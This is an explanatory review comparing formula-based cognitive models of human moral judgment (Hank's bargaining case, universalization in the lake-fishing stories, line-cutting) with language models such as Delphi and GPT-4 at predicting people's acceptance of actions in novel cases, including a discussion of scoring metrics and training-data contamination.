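# Predicting human moral judgment in novel cases: explicit cognitive models and language models

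## What is compared, and how predictions of moral judgment are scored

Moral psychology studies what people find acceptable or wrong and how they arrive at those judgments. Some cognitive scientists in the field write their theories as formulas or procedures that use a few quantities to predict how acceptable people will find an action. Large language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text, predict the same judgments from an ordinary description of the case. Unfamiliar cases are the hardest test of both approaches, because much of everyday morality consists of deciding when a familiar rule does not apply.

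A diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar walks into a deli where five people are waiting in line. When asked whether the customer may order first, 88.37% of 86 people said yes. Only 4.65% of 86 people said that someone whose flight leaves in three hours may skip to the front of an airport security line. Short written cases like these are called vignettes, and the proportion of people who call the action acceptable is the acceptance share. The answers come from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), and the data were published in *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022). Awad, Levine and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a deli, a bathroom or an airport, so different people judged the two cases. Across 25 vignettes, they found that acceptance shares varied by degree, whereas a flat rule against cutting in line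 would have produced a "no" every time.

An acceptance share describes the people asked, here US residents on Amazon's crowd-work site. Awad and colleagues therefore place their work in descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, rather than normative ethics, the study of what is right. A model that gives 88% for the diabetic customer has predicted the crowd correctly, but the crowd could still be wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

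Evaluations of language models often fail to distinguish predicting people's moral judgments from being morally competent. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, in many cases crowd workers' answers. They object that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so no single answer can serve as the truth. This is a good reason not to call a high score moral competence, but it hardly weakens the score as a measure of prediction, because the disagreement is then part of what a model has to predict.

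### What goes in and what comes out

An explicit model is a cognitive model of moral judgment written as a formula or procedure over named quantities, so a reader can follow each step. Its inputs, called features, are morally relevant quantities such as the harm done or the delay caused. For the line-cutting vignettes, Awad and colleagues got the features by asking participants to rate, from −50 to +50, how much better or worse off the cutter, the first person in line, and the last person in line would be. They also asked how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in.

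A formula for a different rule shows the step from features to judgment. A stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbor's property, and Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, give the predicted acceptance share p as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × comp)))

Here "offer" is the sum the stranger will pay, "comp" is the cost of reversing the damage, β sets how heavily that cost counts, and γ sets how sharply the share p responds to changes in the offer. When the offer equals β times the cost, the exponent is zero and p is one half. A larger offer moves p toward 1. The formula takes only numbers, so someone must first turn a sentence about Hank and his neighbor's windows into an offer and a cost. Kwon and colleagues regard this as a central shortcoming of such models.

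A language model takes the sentence itself and returns text, and researchers extract a share from it in various ways. Jin and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, questioned 240 separate instances of each model and studied the spread of the ratings. They had tuned each model's randomness setting to match the human spread as closely as possible, but two of the four models in that experiment still varied significantly less than people did.

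Researchers also differ in how they use language models to predict judgments. Direct prompting means asking the model for a judgment without examples, training on the task or prescribed reasoning steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps, such as who gains and who loses, before it answers. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on cases labeled with human judgments. In a hybrid model, a language model turns the text into features, and an explicit model or a regression computes the judgment from them.

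### Four kinds of novel case

A case can be new to a model in more than one way. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies more than 600 experiments on language systems by the type of generalization they tested, among other things. In its scheme, robustness corresponds roughly to new wording, compositional generalization to new combinations of features, task generalization to a new rule, and domain generalization to a new domain.

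New wording is the mildest kind of novelty. For example, the diabetic customer becomes a woman with low blood sugar in a bakery, and nothing morally relevant changes. An explicit model takes only the case's features as input, so it gives the same answer as long as those stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether language models follow the meaning of reworded cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that they do not respond as people do when a small change in wording changes the meaning.

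Suppose next that the diabetic customer wants sugar and also twenty sandwiches for the office. Urgent need and long delay may each have occurred in earlier cases, but never together. A formula gives a number for any combination, but the number will be wrong if need and delay interact in a way the formula leaves out.

Predicting judgments about a new rule requires more. For their test set, MoralExceptQA, Jin and colleagues made up a summer camp rule against cannonballing into the pool, which exists because the splashes ruin the art in a tent beside it. Judgments should now depend on whether the art gets wet, and waiting times are irrelevant. When Kwon and colleagues took up these cases two years later, no one had worked out an explicit model of the pool rule, so they used a regression.

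An explicit model built for one domain, such as waiting in line, may not apply at all to another, such as overfishing or medical confidentiality, because its quantities have no counterpart there. A language model produces an answer in any domain, but this is not evidence that the answer predicts anyone's judgment.

All of this assumes that we know which cases the model was fitted or trained on. Researchers can usually list the data they used to fit an explicit model, but the training data of a language model are usually unknown to them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of the largest proprietary models typically disclose the date at which the training data end but not the data themselves. Those data may well include published vignettes and people's answers to them, since Jin and colleagues, for example, posted their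 test set on the open web.

Outsiders can try to detect whether a particular text was in a model's training data, because a model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains that this signal is hard to isolate because training sets are large and the texts in them closely resemble texts outside them. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, add that many commercial services return only generated text, not the probabilities that such tests commonly use.

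Writing new vignettes after the training cut-off and putting them to new participants is more dependable, but few studies have done so. Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 studies comparing people with language models used novel scenarios. Nunes and colleagues later wrote matched versions of published vignettes about rules such as "no dogs in the restaurant", and collected new ratings from 115 people. The models' ratings tracked people's on both the old and the new versions. This is strong evidence that the models were not just reproducing published answers. But in one vignette, for example, a blind man with a guide dog became a man with a disability and a service dog, so the experiment mostly tested new wording. Success on it does not guarantee success with an unfamiliar rule.

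### Measures of success

Studies report several measures, which can rank the same predictors differently. The acceptance shares in the following table come from Jin and colleagues and are rounded to whole percentages, but the two predictors are invented.

| Vignette | People | Invented predictor A | Invented predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport line: flight leaves in three hours | 5% | 40% | 7% |
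| Deli line: diabetic customer needs sugar | 88% | 60% | 90% |
| Classroom snack line: child brings the teacher a glass of water | 79% | 60% | 48% |
| Hank paints over a mural by his neighbor's daughter for $10,000 | 8% | 40% | 10% |

Accuracy is the proportion of vignettes on which the predictor agrees with the majority. A gets all four right, and B gets three because its 48% for the glass of water is just under half. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and observed shares. A misses by 35, 28, 19 and 32 points, an average of 28.5, while B misses by 2, 2, 31 and 2, an average of about 9. B is therefore the better choice for predicting how people would divide, despite its lower accuracy.

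Real results show the same pattern. On MoralExceptQA, Kwon and colleagues found that an early-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted directly, reached 84.29% accuracy, and one of their hybrid models reached 84.13%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean absolute error was 0.29 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for the hybrid. Part of the gap in error arose because the hybrid's last step was a regression fitted to people's judgments.

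If the majority says "no" to most vignettes in a set, a predictor that always answers "no" will have high accuracy. F1 addresses this weakness by combining precision (the proportion of the predictor's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the proportion of the true "yes" cases that it finds) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). B gave one "yes", correctly, and missed the other, so for "yes" answers its precision is 1, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.67. For "no" answers its F1 is 0.8. The average of the two, weighted by the number of vignettes of each kind, is 0.73, compared with 1 for A. Jin and colleagues use this weighted average, and on their test set a baseline that always said "no" got 60.81% accuracy but an F1 of only 45.99 out of 100.

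Cross-entropy compares an observed share p with a predicted probability q. It is −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], averaged over the vignettes, and lower is better. It grows without limit as a predictor approaches certainty about an answer that some people reject. Predictor A scores 0.56 and predictor B scores 0.39. A perfect predictor would score 0.34 here rather than zero, because people were divided.

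The baseline that always said "no" also shows how mean absolute error can mislead, by ranking a predictor that ignores the case above one that uses it but is overconfident. The baseline's error was 0.258, better than the 0.38 of a chain-of-thought prompt that Jin and colleagues had modeled on theories of moral reasoning, although the prompt had a much higher F1 score, 64.47. The baseline's probabilities were presumably near one half, because its cross-entropy was 0.70. A constant forecast of one half scores 0.69, whereas certainty of "no" would have made the cross-entropy infinite.

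Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the observed shares. A correlates with people at 0.996 despite its large misses, and B at 0.93. A predictor that put every share exactly ten points too high would correlate perfectly. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a real case in which researchers compared two older OpenAI models with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. The correlation was high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions too favorably and bad ones too harshly.

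### Human disagreement as a floor on error

Even a perfect model of public opinion would show some error, because the observed share is an estimate from a limited number of people. Suppose 86 participants read the same vignette and are split at random into two groups of 43. If the wider population were evenly divided on the case, the two groups' shares would differ by about 8.6 points on average, and no predictor that works from the vignette could foresee that difference. The full sample is twice the size of each group, so its share would typically miss the population's by half as much, about 4.3 points. A predictor that gave the population's share exactly would therefore still have a mean absolute error of about 4.3 points against samples of that kind.

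The floor is lower where people nearly agree (a little under 3 points for the diabetic customer), and quadrupling the number of participants halves it. A model's error can fall below the floor by luck, or because its builders fitted the model to the same answers they used to score it, so an error well below the floor is grounds for suspicion. Yes/no scores are also less reliable when opinion is closely divided. If 52% of the population accepts an action, about a third of samples of 86 people will show a majority against it.

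The same noise sets a ceiling on correlation. Two studies estimated this ceiling for ratings of images, which are not moral judgments but pose the same statistical problem. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) had about seven ratings per image and estimated that no model could correlate with the average ratings at more than 0.737. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compared models with people's reports of their emotions. The best model came within 2% of the ceiling for disgust and sadness but reached only 56 to 68% of it for arousal, a shortfall that noise in the human ratings could not explain. Comparisons of language models with human participants seldom estimate this ceiling. Hullman and colleagues found that few of the studies they examined considered noise or bias in the human data.

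## The case for explicit models: moral judgment as a calculation over a few quantities

Most of the people who let the diabetic customer order first had probably never thought about diabetics in deli lines, yet they were able to answer and largely agreed. Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Joshua Tenenbaum, Fiery Cushman and other cognitive scientists regard this ability to judge new cases as the main reason to write explicit models. A new case has no existing verdict to look up, so people must have some way of working out an answer, and a researcher should be able to write that method down.

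Knowing the rules is not enough to predict people's moral judgments. Awad and colleagues describe a sign that bans vehicles from a park. Read literally, the ban covers ambulances and wheelchairs but perhaps not drones, yet few people would turn an ambulance away. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *When rules are over-ruled* why rules have such gaps. A rule saves effort because it covers many situations with one instruction, and a rule detailed enough to get every situation right would be too specific to reuse. So it makes sense to follow rules most of the time and reason afresh when a rule fits a case badly.

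People might judge a new case by comparing it with similar cases they remember, rather than by calculating. Levine and colleagues tried to make this difficult by writing fantastical stories with no obvious parallel in the participants' lives and varying the quantities in them. If judgments shift with the quantities as a formula predicts, comparison with remembered cases is a less plausible explanation, though the experiments cannot rule it out.

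### Bargaining with an absent neighbor

Contractualism is the view that an action is acceptable if those affected would agree to it under suitable conditions. Virtual bargaining is its psychological counterpart, the theory that people judge an action by imagining what the affected parties would agree to if they could negotiate. The story of Hank and the stranger who pays for damage to his neighbor's property is a test of whether people judge actions this way.

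Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, presented the story to 360 people on Amazon's crowd-work site, divided equally among six offers: $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1 million, or a threat to kill Hank's son. Each participant judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbor's mailbox blue to demolishing his house. Another 100 people estimated the smallest sum for which Hank would let the stranger do the same things to Hank's own property. Acceptance of the damage rose with the offer and fell as the estimated sum grew.

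The formula for Hank's case in the previous section comes from this paper:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × comp)))

"Comp" is the compensation that an owner would demand. People's estimates of it varied widely, so Levine and colleagues took the 90th percentile, an amount that would satisfy about nine owners in ten. The multiplier β raises this amount to account for the neighbor's trouble, hurt feelings and any damage to the friendship. Kwon and colleagues later used the cost of repair instead of the compensation demanded.

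Levine and colleagues raised the dollar sums in the formula to the power of 0.25, a value they fitted to the data, so that each further dollar counts for less than the one before. A sum of $10,000 becomes 10 units, and $1 million becomes 31.6. The following table uses a compensation demand of $10,000, with β = 2 and γ (the sharpness of the response) = 0.05. All three values are illustrative and do not come from the study.

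| Offer | Offer in units | Offer − β × comp | Predicted share p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5.6 | −14.4 | 33% |
| $1 million | 31.6 | 11.6 | 64% |
| Life of Hank's son, valued at $20 million | 66.9 | 46.9 | 91% |

Multiplying the offer by a thousand roughly doubles the predicted share. People's actual answers followed a similar pattern. Money raised acceptance to about 60% at most, while the threat to Hank's son raised it above 90%. Levine and colleagues admit that they chose the $20 million figure arbitrarily.

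The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.935 across sixty combinations of offer and damage, a close fit for a formula with a handful of adjustable numbers. But the researchers fitted those numbers to the same judgments, so the correlation measures how well the formula describes this experiment, not how well it would predict another one.

A good fit also doesn't establish that people are bargaining. In 2024 Levine and colleagues considered several rival explanations of the same data. If people followed a strict rule against touching other people's property, neither the offer nor the damage would affect their judgments. Under a more lenient rule, only the damage would. But people would respond to both if they wanted to maximize total welfare, or if they thought Hank should satisfy his own preferences, which include some concern for his neighbor. The acceptance shares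 cannot distinguish these two explanations from bargaining.

The researchers therefore also asked how much of the money Hank owed his neighbor. Someone who maximizes total welfare and recognizes that money matters less to the rich should split it evenly, whatever the damage. If concern for the neighbor drives the payment, it should depend on the damage, with no reason to favor an even split. Two people bargaining might agree on an even split, on a payment based on the damage, or on giving the neighbor the whole offer when it is too small to cover the harm. The answers clustered around all three amounts.

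A mixture of the two accounts could produce the same clusters, so Levine and colleagues ran a second study. Hank can now earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve, whose name he picked from the phone book. He has also read about Carol, whose house was repainted by mistake. If general concern for others explained the payments, Hank would owe Steve and Carol about the same. Of 163 participants, 42.3% thought it best to accept and pay only Steve, and nobody chose to pay only Carol. 1.8% wanted the money to go to charity, where it would presumably do more good than with a typical homeowner.

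In another study, 582 people read that the neighbor was either very reasonable or very unreasonable. Painting the house and sharing the money was more popular when he was reasonable. This supports the idea that people consider the particular person affected. It is weaker evidence that they simulate a negotiation, because they also learned from the story whether the neighbor would probably agree.

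Many participants did not bargain. In the first study, 59.7% rejected every case, and in the second, 41.7% said that Hank should refuse. When Levine and colleagues excluded those who always refused and repeated their regression on the remaining 123 people, the offer still had an effect, but its coefficient fell from 0.136 to 0.073. Some of those who refused may have imagined a bargain and concluded that the neighbor would be furious. Others may think that people should follow the rule whatever the offer.

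An acceptance share of 40% could mean that everyone is torn, or that six people in ten refuse at any price and the rest accept. In the 2018 formula, money has limited influence because additional money has diminishing value, but a large group that refuses at any price would produce much the same ceiling. The formula can describe the overall acceptance share either way, but its parameters would probably be wrong for predicting a population with fewer people who always refuse.

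The wording of the question matters too. When Levine and colleagues asked 24 people in 2018 to answer in their own words, 74% said Hank should paint the house for $1 million, and many of them brought up paying the neighbor unprompted. But only 43% said there was an ethical way to accept. One participant wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars."

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

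Imagining a negotiation becomes harder as the number of people affected grows. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied a simpler procedure called universalization, in which people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it did so. The restriction to people who want to do it is essential. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone can safely be free to become one because few people want to.

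In one study, about 600 people judged whether an action was acceptable in stories like this one. Twenty vacationers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook goes on sale. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and asks each of the others about it. In one version of the story, nobody else is interested. In the other, all of them would like to use it but have decided not to, because they worry about the fish. John would be the only user in both versions, so his hook would do no harm. Yet 76% of participants found his action acceptable when nobody else was interested, and only 44% did when everybody was. These percentages include parallel stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams.

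The model compares two imaginary worlds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is how well things go for everyone if nobody acts, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people act. The parameter τ sets how strongly the difference between the two affects the judgment. Here β is a general leaning toward "yes" or "no", unrelated to the β in Hank's formula.

Suppose eight people are interested in the hook. Let U be 0 while the fish survive and −40 once they are gone, with τ = 0.05 and β = −1 (again, illustrative values). If seven hooks are enough to destroy the fish, U(0) − U(8) is 40. The exponent is 0.05 × 40 − 1 = 1, and p is 27%. In a bigger lake that can withstand ten hooks, U(8) is still 0, the exponent is −1, and p is 73%. The parameters and the number of interested people are the same in both cases. A model based only on the actual effects of John's hook would compare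 U(0) with U(1), which are equal in both lakes, so it would make the same prediction for both.

People might instead infer from the other vacationers' restraint that using the hook violates an unwritten norm. To test this, Levine and colleagues told 250 people, in both versions of the story, that all the other vacationers were interested in the hook but would stick to traditional fishing out of personal commitment. When many hooks would destroy the fish, 51% accepted John's action, compared with 93% when any number of hooks was harmless. A norm equally visible in both versions does not easily explain this 42-point gap.

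Another experiment varied who would suffer. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that, if everyone used it, would kill the fish without hurting his own business. Acceptance still fell from 71% when nobody else was interested in using the oil to about 42% when everyone was. People evidently considered the welfare of all the lake's users, not just whether John's plan would defeat itself.

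In the most demanding test of the formula, 350 people each judged John's action with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 others interested. For some participants, harm began after four hooks and the fish died out at seven, while for the others harm began after ten and the fish died out at thirteen. Acceptance fell most steeply where the number of interested people passed the danger point, and the same values of τ and β fitted both groups well. The fit improved when the researchers replaced their idealized U with a separate group's ratings of how much better or worse off the fishermen would be.

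This is better evidence than the correlation for Hank, because the model had to account for two lakes without any adjustment between them. But Levine and colleagues fitted it only to the 27% of participants whose answers varied with the number of interested people. Another 55% always accepted John's action and 18% always rejected it, so in that sample a change in the other vacationers' interest could move the overall acceptance share by at most 27 points. The researchers had recruited 700 people and excluded half for failing control questions, so the results describe people who followed a fairly intricate story.

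Children show a weaker version of the pattern. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to approve if no one else wanted a rock, but the effect was small. About 79% of those who heard two stories of this kind gave the same answer to both.

### What a line is for

Hank's choice and John's are deliberately unusual, whereas Awad and colleagues chose everyday lines. Of their 407 participants, 301 passed the attention check.

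Awad and colleagues found that a simple rule could not account for people's judgments about who may skip a line. The rule allows people to skip if they want something other than the line's main service, as when a deli customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants a clean one. The researchers labeled every vignette by whether the person wanted the main service, such as buying food at the deli, using the toilet, or passing through airport security. The rule fails for the diabetic customer, whom most people would let go first even though he wants to buy food.

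Awad and colleagues represent a judgment about cutting in line as a network with three layers. The network extends an existing tool, the conditional preference network, which records preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine to white when there is meat for dinner. The first layer describes the scene, including the location and the reason for cutting in. The second contains people's evaluations of the scene, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be. The third is the verdict. The researchers drew arrows from the scene to the evaluations, and from the evaluations to the verdict, where statistical tests found an effect.

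A direct arrow also runs from the location to the verdict. People judged cutting in at the airport differently from cutting in at the deli or the bathroom, but the tests found no difference between the deli and the bathroom. Awad and colleagues interpret the direct arrow as fast thinking, in which people apply a rule as soon as they recognize the situation. They interpret the longer path through the evaluations as slow thinking about consequences and about what everyone could agree to. This interpretation goes beyond the data, since nobody measured how fast participants thought.

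Of all the evaluations, the one most strongly correlated with the verdict was universalization, or how people would fare if everyone in this situation cut in line. The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect, which is surprising given the sympathy for the diabetic customer. Perhaps his need counts through universalization. Urgent medical needs are rare, so letting everyone who has one cut in would do the other customers little harm.

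The 2022 version of the paper shows which quantities are connected but does not test how accurately the network predicts. In the 2024 journal version, Awad and colleagues report that the network predicted participants' judgments better than XGBoost and support vector machines, two standard methods that learn patterns from labeled examples. This result supports building the structure of the judgment into a model when data are limited to a few hundred people, although the comparison covers only one rule.

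### What the agent was trying to do

None of these models includes a person's reasons for acting, which matter a great deal in other cases. In one case, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one. In a variant, the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. One person dies and five survive in both cases, so a formula that counts deaths gives both the same score. Many people still think it is worse to use someone's body to stop the trolley.

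Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg, Levine and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, built a model that computes the difference. It starts from a diagram of the agent's options, the effects of each option, and the value the agent places on those effects. An observer sees what the agent did, assumes he chose the option he considered best, and infers what he wanted from that choice.

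The model infers whether the agent intended an effect from what he would have done if his action had not produced it. On the ordinary side track, the bystander would have diverted the trolley even if nobody had been standing there, so the death is a side effect. On the loop, diverting the trolley onto an empty track would have saved no one. He would have had no reason to do it, so hitting the person was part of his plan. The model's predicted judgment depends on both the outcomes and the inferred intention.

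This kind of model should generalize because it works from the causal structure of a case. It treats a trolley, a flood and a falling crane alike if their causal diagrams match. But someone has to draw the diagram, and for a new story that may take most of the effort.

### Choosing between procedures

The models so far describe different procedures, and a person facing a new case has to use one of them. Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose a theory that connects them. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since this is almost never possible, people use procedures that take less effort and approximate the outcome closely enough. Imagining a bargain takes considerable effort and suits cases that involve few people. Universalization leaves out most details about individuals and works when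 many people are involved. Following a rule takes the least effort, because the rule stores the result of earlier agreements.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, express the theory mathematically, in a paper that recommends it as a guide for AI systems. They measure the quality of an arrangement x by the Nash product, which comes from the economics of bargaining:

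Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Each Δu is how much one of the N people affected gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose that Hank's neighbor would demand $10,000 to have his house painted and the stranger offers Hank $1 million. For simplicity, let dollars measure how well off each man is. If Hank pays the neighbor $505,000, both men gain $495,000, which gives the largest possible product of their gains. If Hank pays him $10,000, the neighbor gains nothing and the product is zero.

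The ideal bargain is therefore close to an even split, which many participants chose in Hank's case. Others wanted him to pay roughly what the neighbor would demand and keep the rest. The Nash product ranks that arrangement very low, so it explains only one of the two clusters in the payment data.

People also have to take into account the effort of finding a good arrangement. In the theory they choose the procedure m with the highest value of

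E[Δu₁(x_m) × … × Δu_N(x_m) − C(m, x_m)]

Here x_m is the arrangement that procedure m leads to, and E is an average over the person's uncertainty about what others want. C is the cost of the procedure, including thinking, remembering rules and gathering information. Suppose that following the rule costs 1 and imagining a bargain costs 4. When someone simply wants to borrow a neighbor's ladder without asking, the rule might yield a benefit of 10 and the bargain 11. The rule wins by 9 to 7. When a stranger offers a million dollars, the rule might yield 2 and the bargain 20, and the bargain wins by 16 to 1. (These numbers are invented.)

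A person would seemingly have to work out the better answer in a particular case before finding out that a rule gives a bad one, and then the rule has saved no effort. Levine and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2024 and suggested that people may start to reason about agreements when a situation strikes them as unusual. The formula also subtracts a cost from a product of several people's gains, and the size of that product depends on the units and the number of people. Without a common scale, the formula cannot determine when someone should stop following the rule.

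The theory is hard to use for prediction, mainly because we don't know how much mental effort rule-following and bargaining each take. If a researcher can choose these amounts after seeing the judgments, the theory can fit almost any mixture of the two. More specific models could reduce this freedom. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works toward a probabilistic version of virtual bargaining. *How do People Universalize?* compares people's judgments with simulations of a world where nobody respects lines. The simulated people differ in how far ahead they plan and how deeply they reason about one another, so the amount of effort is part of the model.

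A more basic objection is that bargaining is the wrong picture of morality. Stanford and Poulin argue in *The difference between street parking and slavery* that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside rather than as terms they could renegotiate. The participant who found painting the house unethical but obviously worth a million dollars fits this description fairly well. Levine and colleagues can answer that a stored rule may feel absolute even if agreement is what makes it useful. Either way, predicting acceptance shares depends on how often people treat a rule as absolute, and in Hank's case more than half did.

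### One family of cases at a time

The obvious objection to these models is that researchers built each one for a single family of cases and fitted its parameters to those cases. The formula for Hank's case, for example, doesn't apply to the lake case. A model that works only on the kind of case it was built for doesn't explain how people judge new cases.

Many of the predictions did not depend on fitted parameters. As long as γ and β are positive, Hank's action should become more acceptable as the offer grows and less acceptable as the damage gets worse. Universalization implies that John's hook is less acceptable when others want one too, and Levine and colleagues preregistered the studies that tested this. They then found the same effect with mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams. Universalization also helped predict judgments about lines, where answers to the universalization question tracked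 the verdicts more closely than any other rating did.

Explicit models have also predicted judgments with numerical accuracy across several rules. Kwon and colleagues combined explicit models with feature values supplied by people and tested them on MoralExceptQA, which includes Hank's case, lines and the invented pool rule. This approach had the lowest mean absolute error (0.08) and the highest F1 (88.27) of all the methods they compared. The scores show that a few well-chosen quantities can contain a lot of information about moral judgments, but they are not evidence of transfer from one rule to another, because each rule had its own model and the pool rule had only a regression.

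The directional predictions are therefore the strongest evidence that explicit models generalize, but predicting a share also requires the parameters and the exact form of the equation. Levine and colleagues published two equations for Hank's case. The 2018 formula uses the difference between the offer and the adjusted compensation, each raised to the power of 0.25. The 2024 regression uses their logarithms, with a coefficient of 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for the compensation. Both describe how acceptance changes within the range the researchers tested.

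Outside that range, the two models can disagree even about whether the predicted share rises or falls. With the same illustrative parameters, multiplying both the million-dollar offer and the $10,000 compensation demand from the table above by 100 raises the 2018 formula's predicted share from 64% to 86%. The same change slightly lowers the 2024 regression's prediction, because compensation has the larger coefficient. Someone would have to ask people about a $100 million offer to find out which is right.

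## The case for language models: learning moral judgment from text

To write an explicit model of when it is acceptable to ignore a phone call, a researcher would have to choose the features, such as who is calling and at what hour, decide how they combine, and collect judgments to set the weights. A language model can predict the judgment from just a sentence describing the case. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) tested many such sentences on Delphi, a language model they had trained to predict people's moral judgments. For ignoring a friend's call, Delphi's output was "It's okay" during working hours and "It's rude" outside them. For ignoring a boss's call, its output was that this was wrong during working hours, unless the person was in a meeting, and okay after working hours.

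A formula that adds one weight for the caller and another for the hour cannot produce this reversal, whatever the weights. Someone would have to think of the interaction and add a term for it, whereas Delphi learned it from examples. A model trained on enough text may have learned many such regularities, including those that cognitive scientists have written as formulas.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides some evidence that language models can find the relevant features without help. Philosophers had written scoring guides for a set of moral dilemmas, listing the considerations a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar asked language models to write guides for 100 of these dilemmas, and an automated judge checked how much of the philosophers' content they included. Three leading models covered 84 to 89% of it. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered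 86%, so the test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Predicting people's judgments also requires giving each consideration the weight that people give it, which is harder than listing considerations.

### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgments

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Delphi work, gives two reasons for learning from examples instead of rules. Abstract rules are hard to apply when they conflict, as they do when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. Researchers who write the rules also have to decide which principles to consider, so their own moral views enter the model. Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that one could discover people's underlying moral principles by collecting their judgments on many cases.

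Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B further trained on common-sense questions. Moral judgments often depend on common sense, such as knowing that it is dangerous for a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. They then trained the model on 1.7 million moral judgments from four existing datasets, a collection they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. For each situation, Delphi learned to produce a label (positive, negative or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

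The 1.7 million items come from fewer than 1.7 million separate human answers, because Jiang and colleagues produced many of them by negating statements, turning them into questions, or joining an action to its context. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first version of Delphi, points out that three of the original datasets draw largely or entirely on one Reddit forum, where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Two of the three are still in the 2025 collection, and one of those two supplies about 1.5 million of its items. The crowd workers who made the judgments were mostly white, educated Americans.

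Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the right judgment on 92.8% of a sample of 1,000 items held out from training. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples in the prompt and 82.8% with them, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. These comparisons favor Delphi, which was trained on items of the same type, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

A better argument for learned judgment comes from training Delphi on less data. With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than two thousand, it reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the full set. Since so few examples could hardly have taught it everyday morality from scratch, most of what it needed must have been in the language model already.

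Held-out items come from the same sources as the training items, so they are only mildly novel. Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple actions. For example, Delphi judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Its accuracy was 16.1 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. Whenever added context moved people's judgments up or down, Delphi's moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount. This is good evidence that Delphi can handle new combinations of features, although most of the actions were familiar, like skipping work or mowing the lawn.

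None of these results shows whether Delphi can predict what share of people would accept an action. Its accuracy score counts "positive" and "up to the individual" as the same answer, and an action that 55% of people accept gets the same label as one that everybody accepts. The explicit models in the previous section predicted those shares, so Delphi's 92.8% accuracy is not comparable with their errors.

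### Why Delphi's builders still want rules

Jiang and colleagues recommend combining Delphi with explicit moral principles, partly because of its biases. They tested it on about 8,000 statements of human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", pairing 38 rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with about 6% of those about socioeconomic groups, such as rich, poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, disagreement fell to 0.2%.

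This is ambiguous as an argument about prediction, because if the crowd workers shared a prejudice, a rule that removed it would make the model fairer but less accurate. Rawls faced the same difficulty, and later argued that moral theory must use principles to correct common judgments as well as judgments to correct principles.

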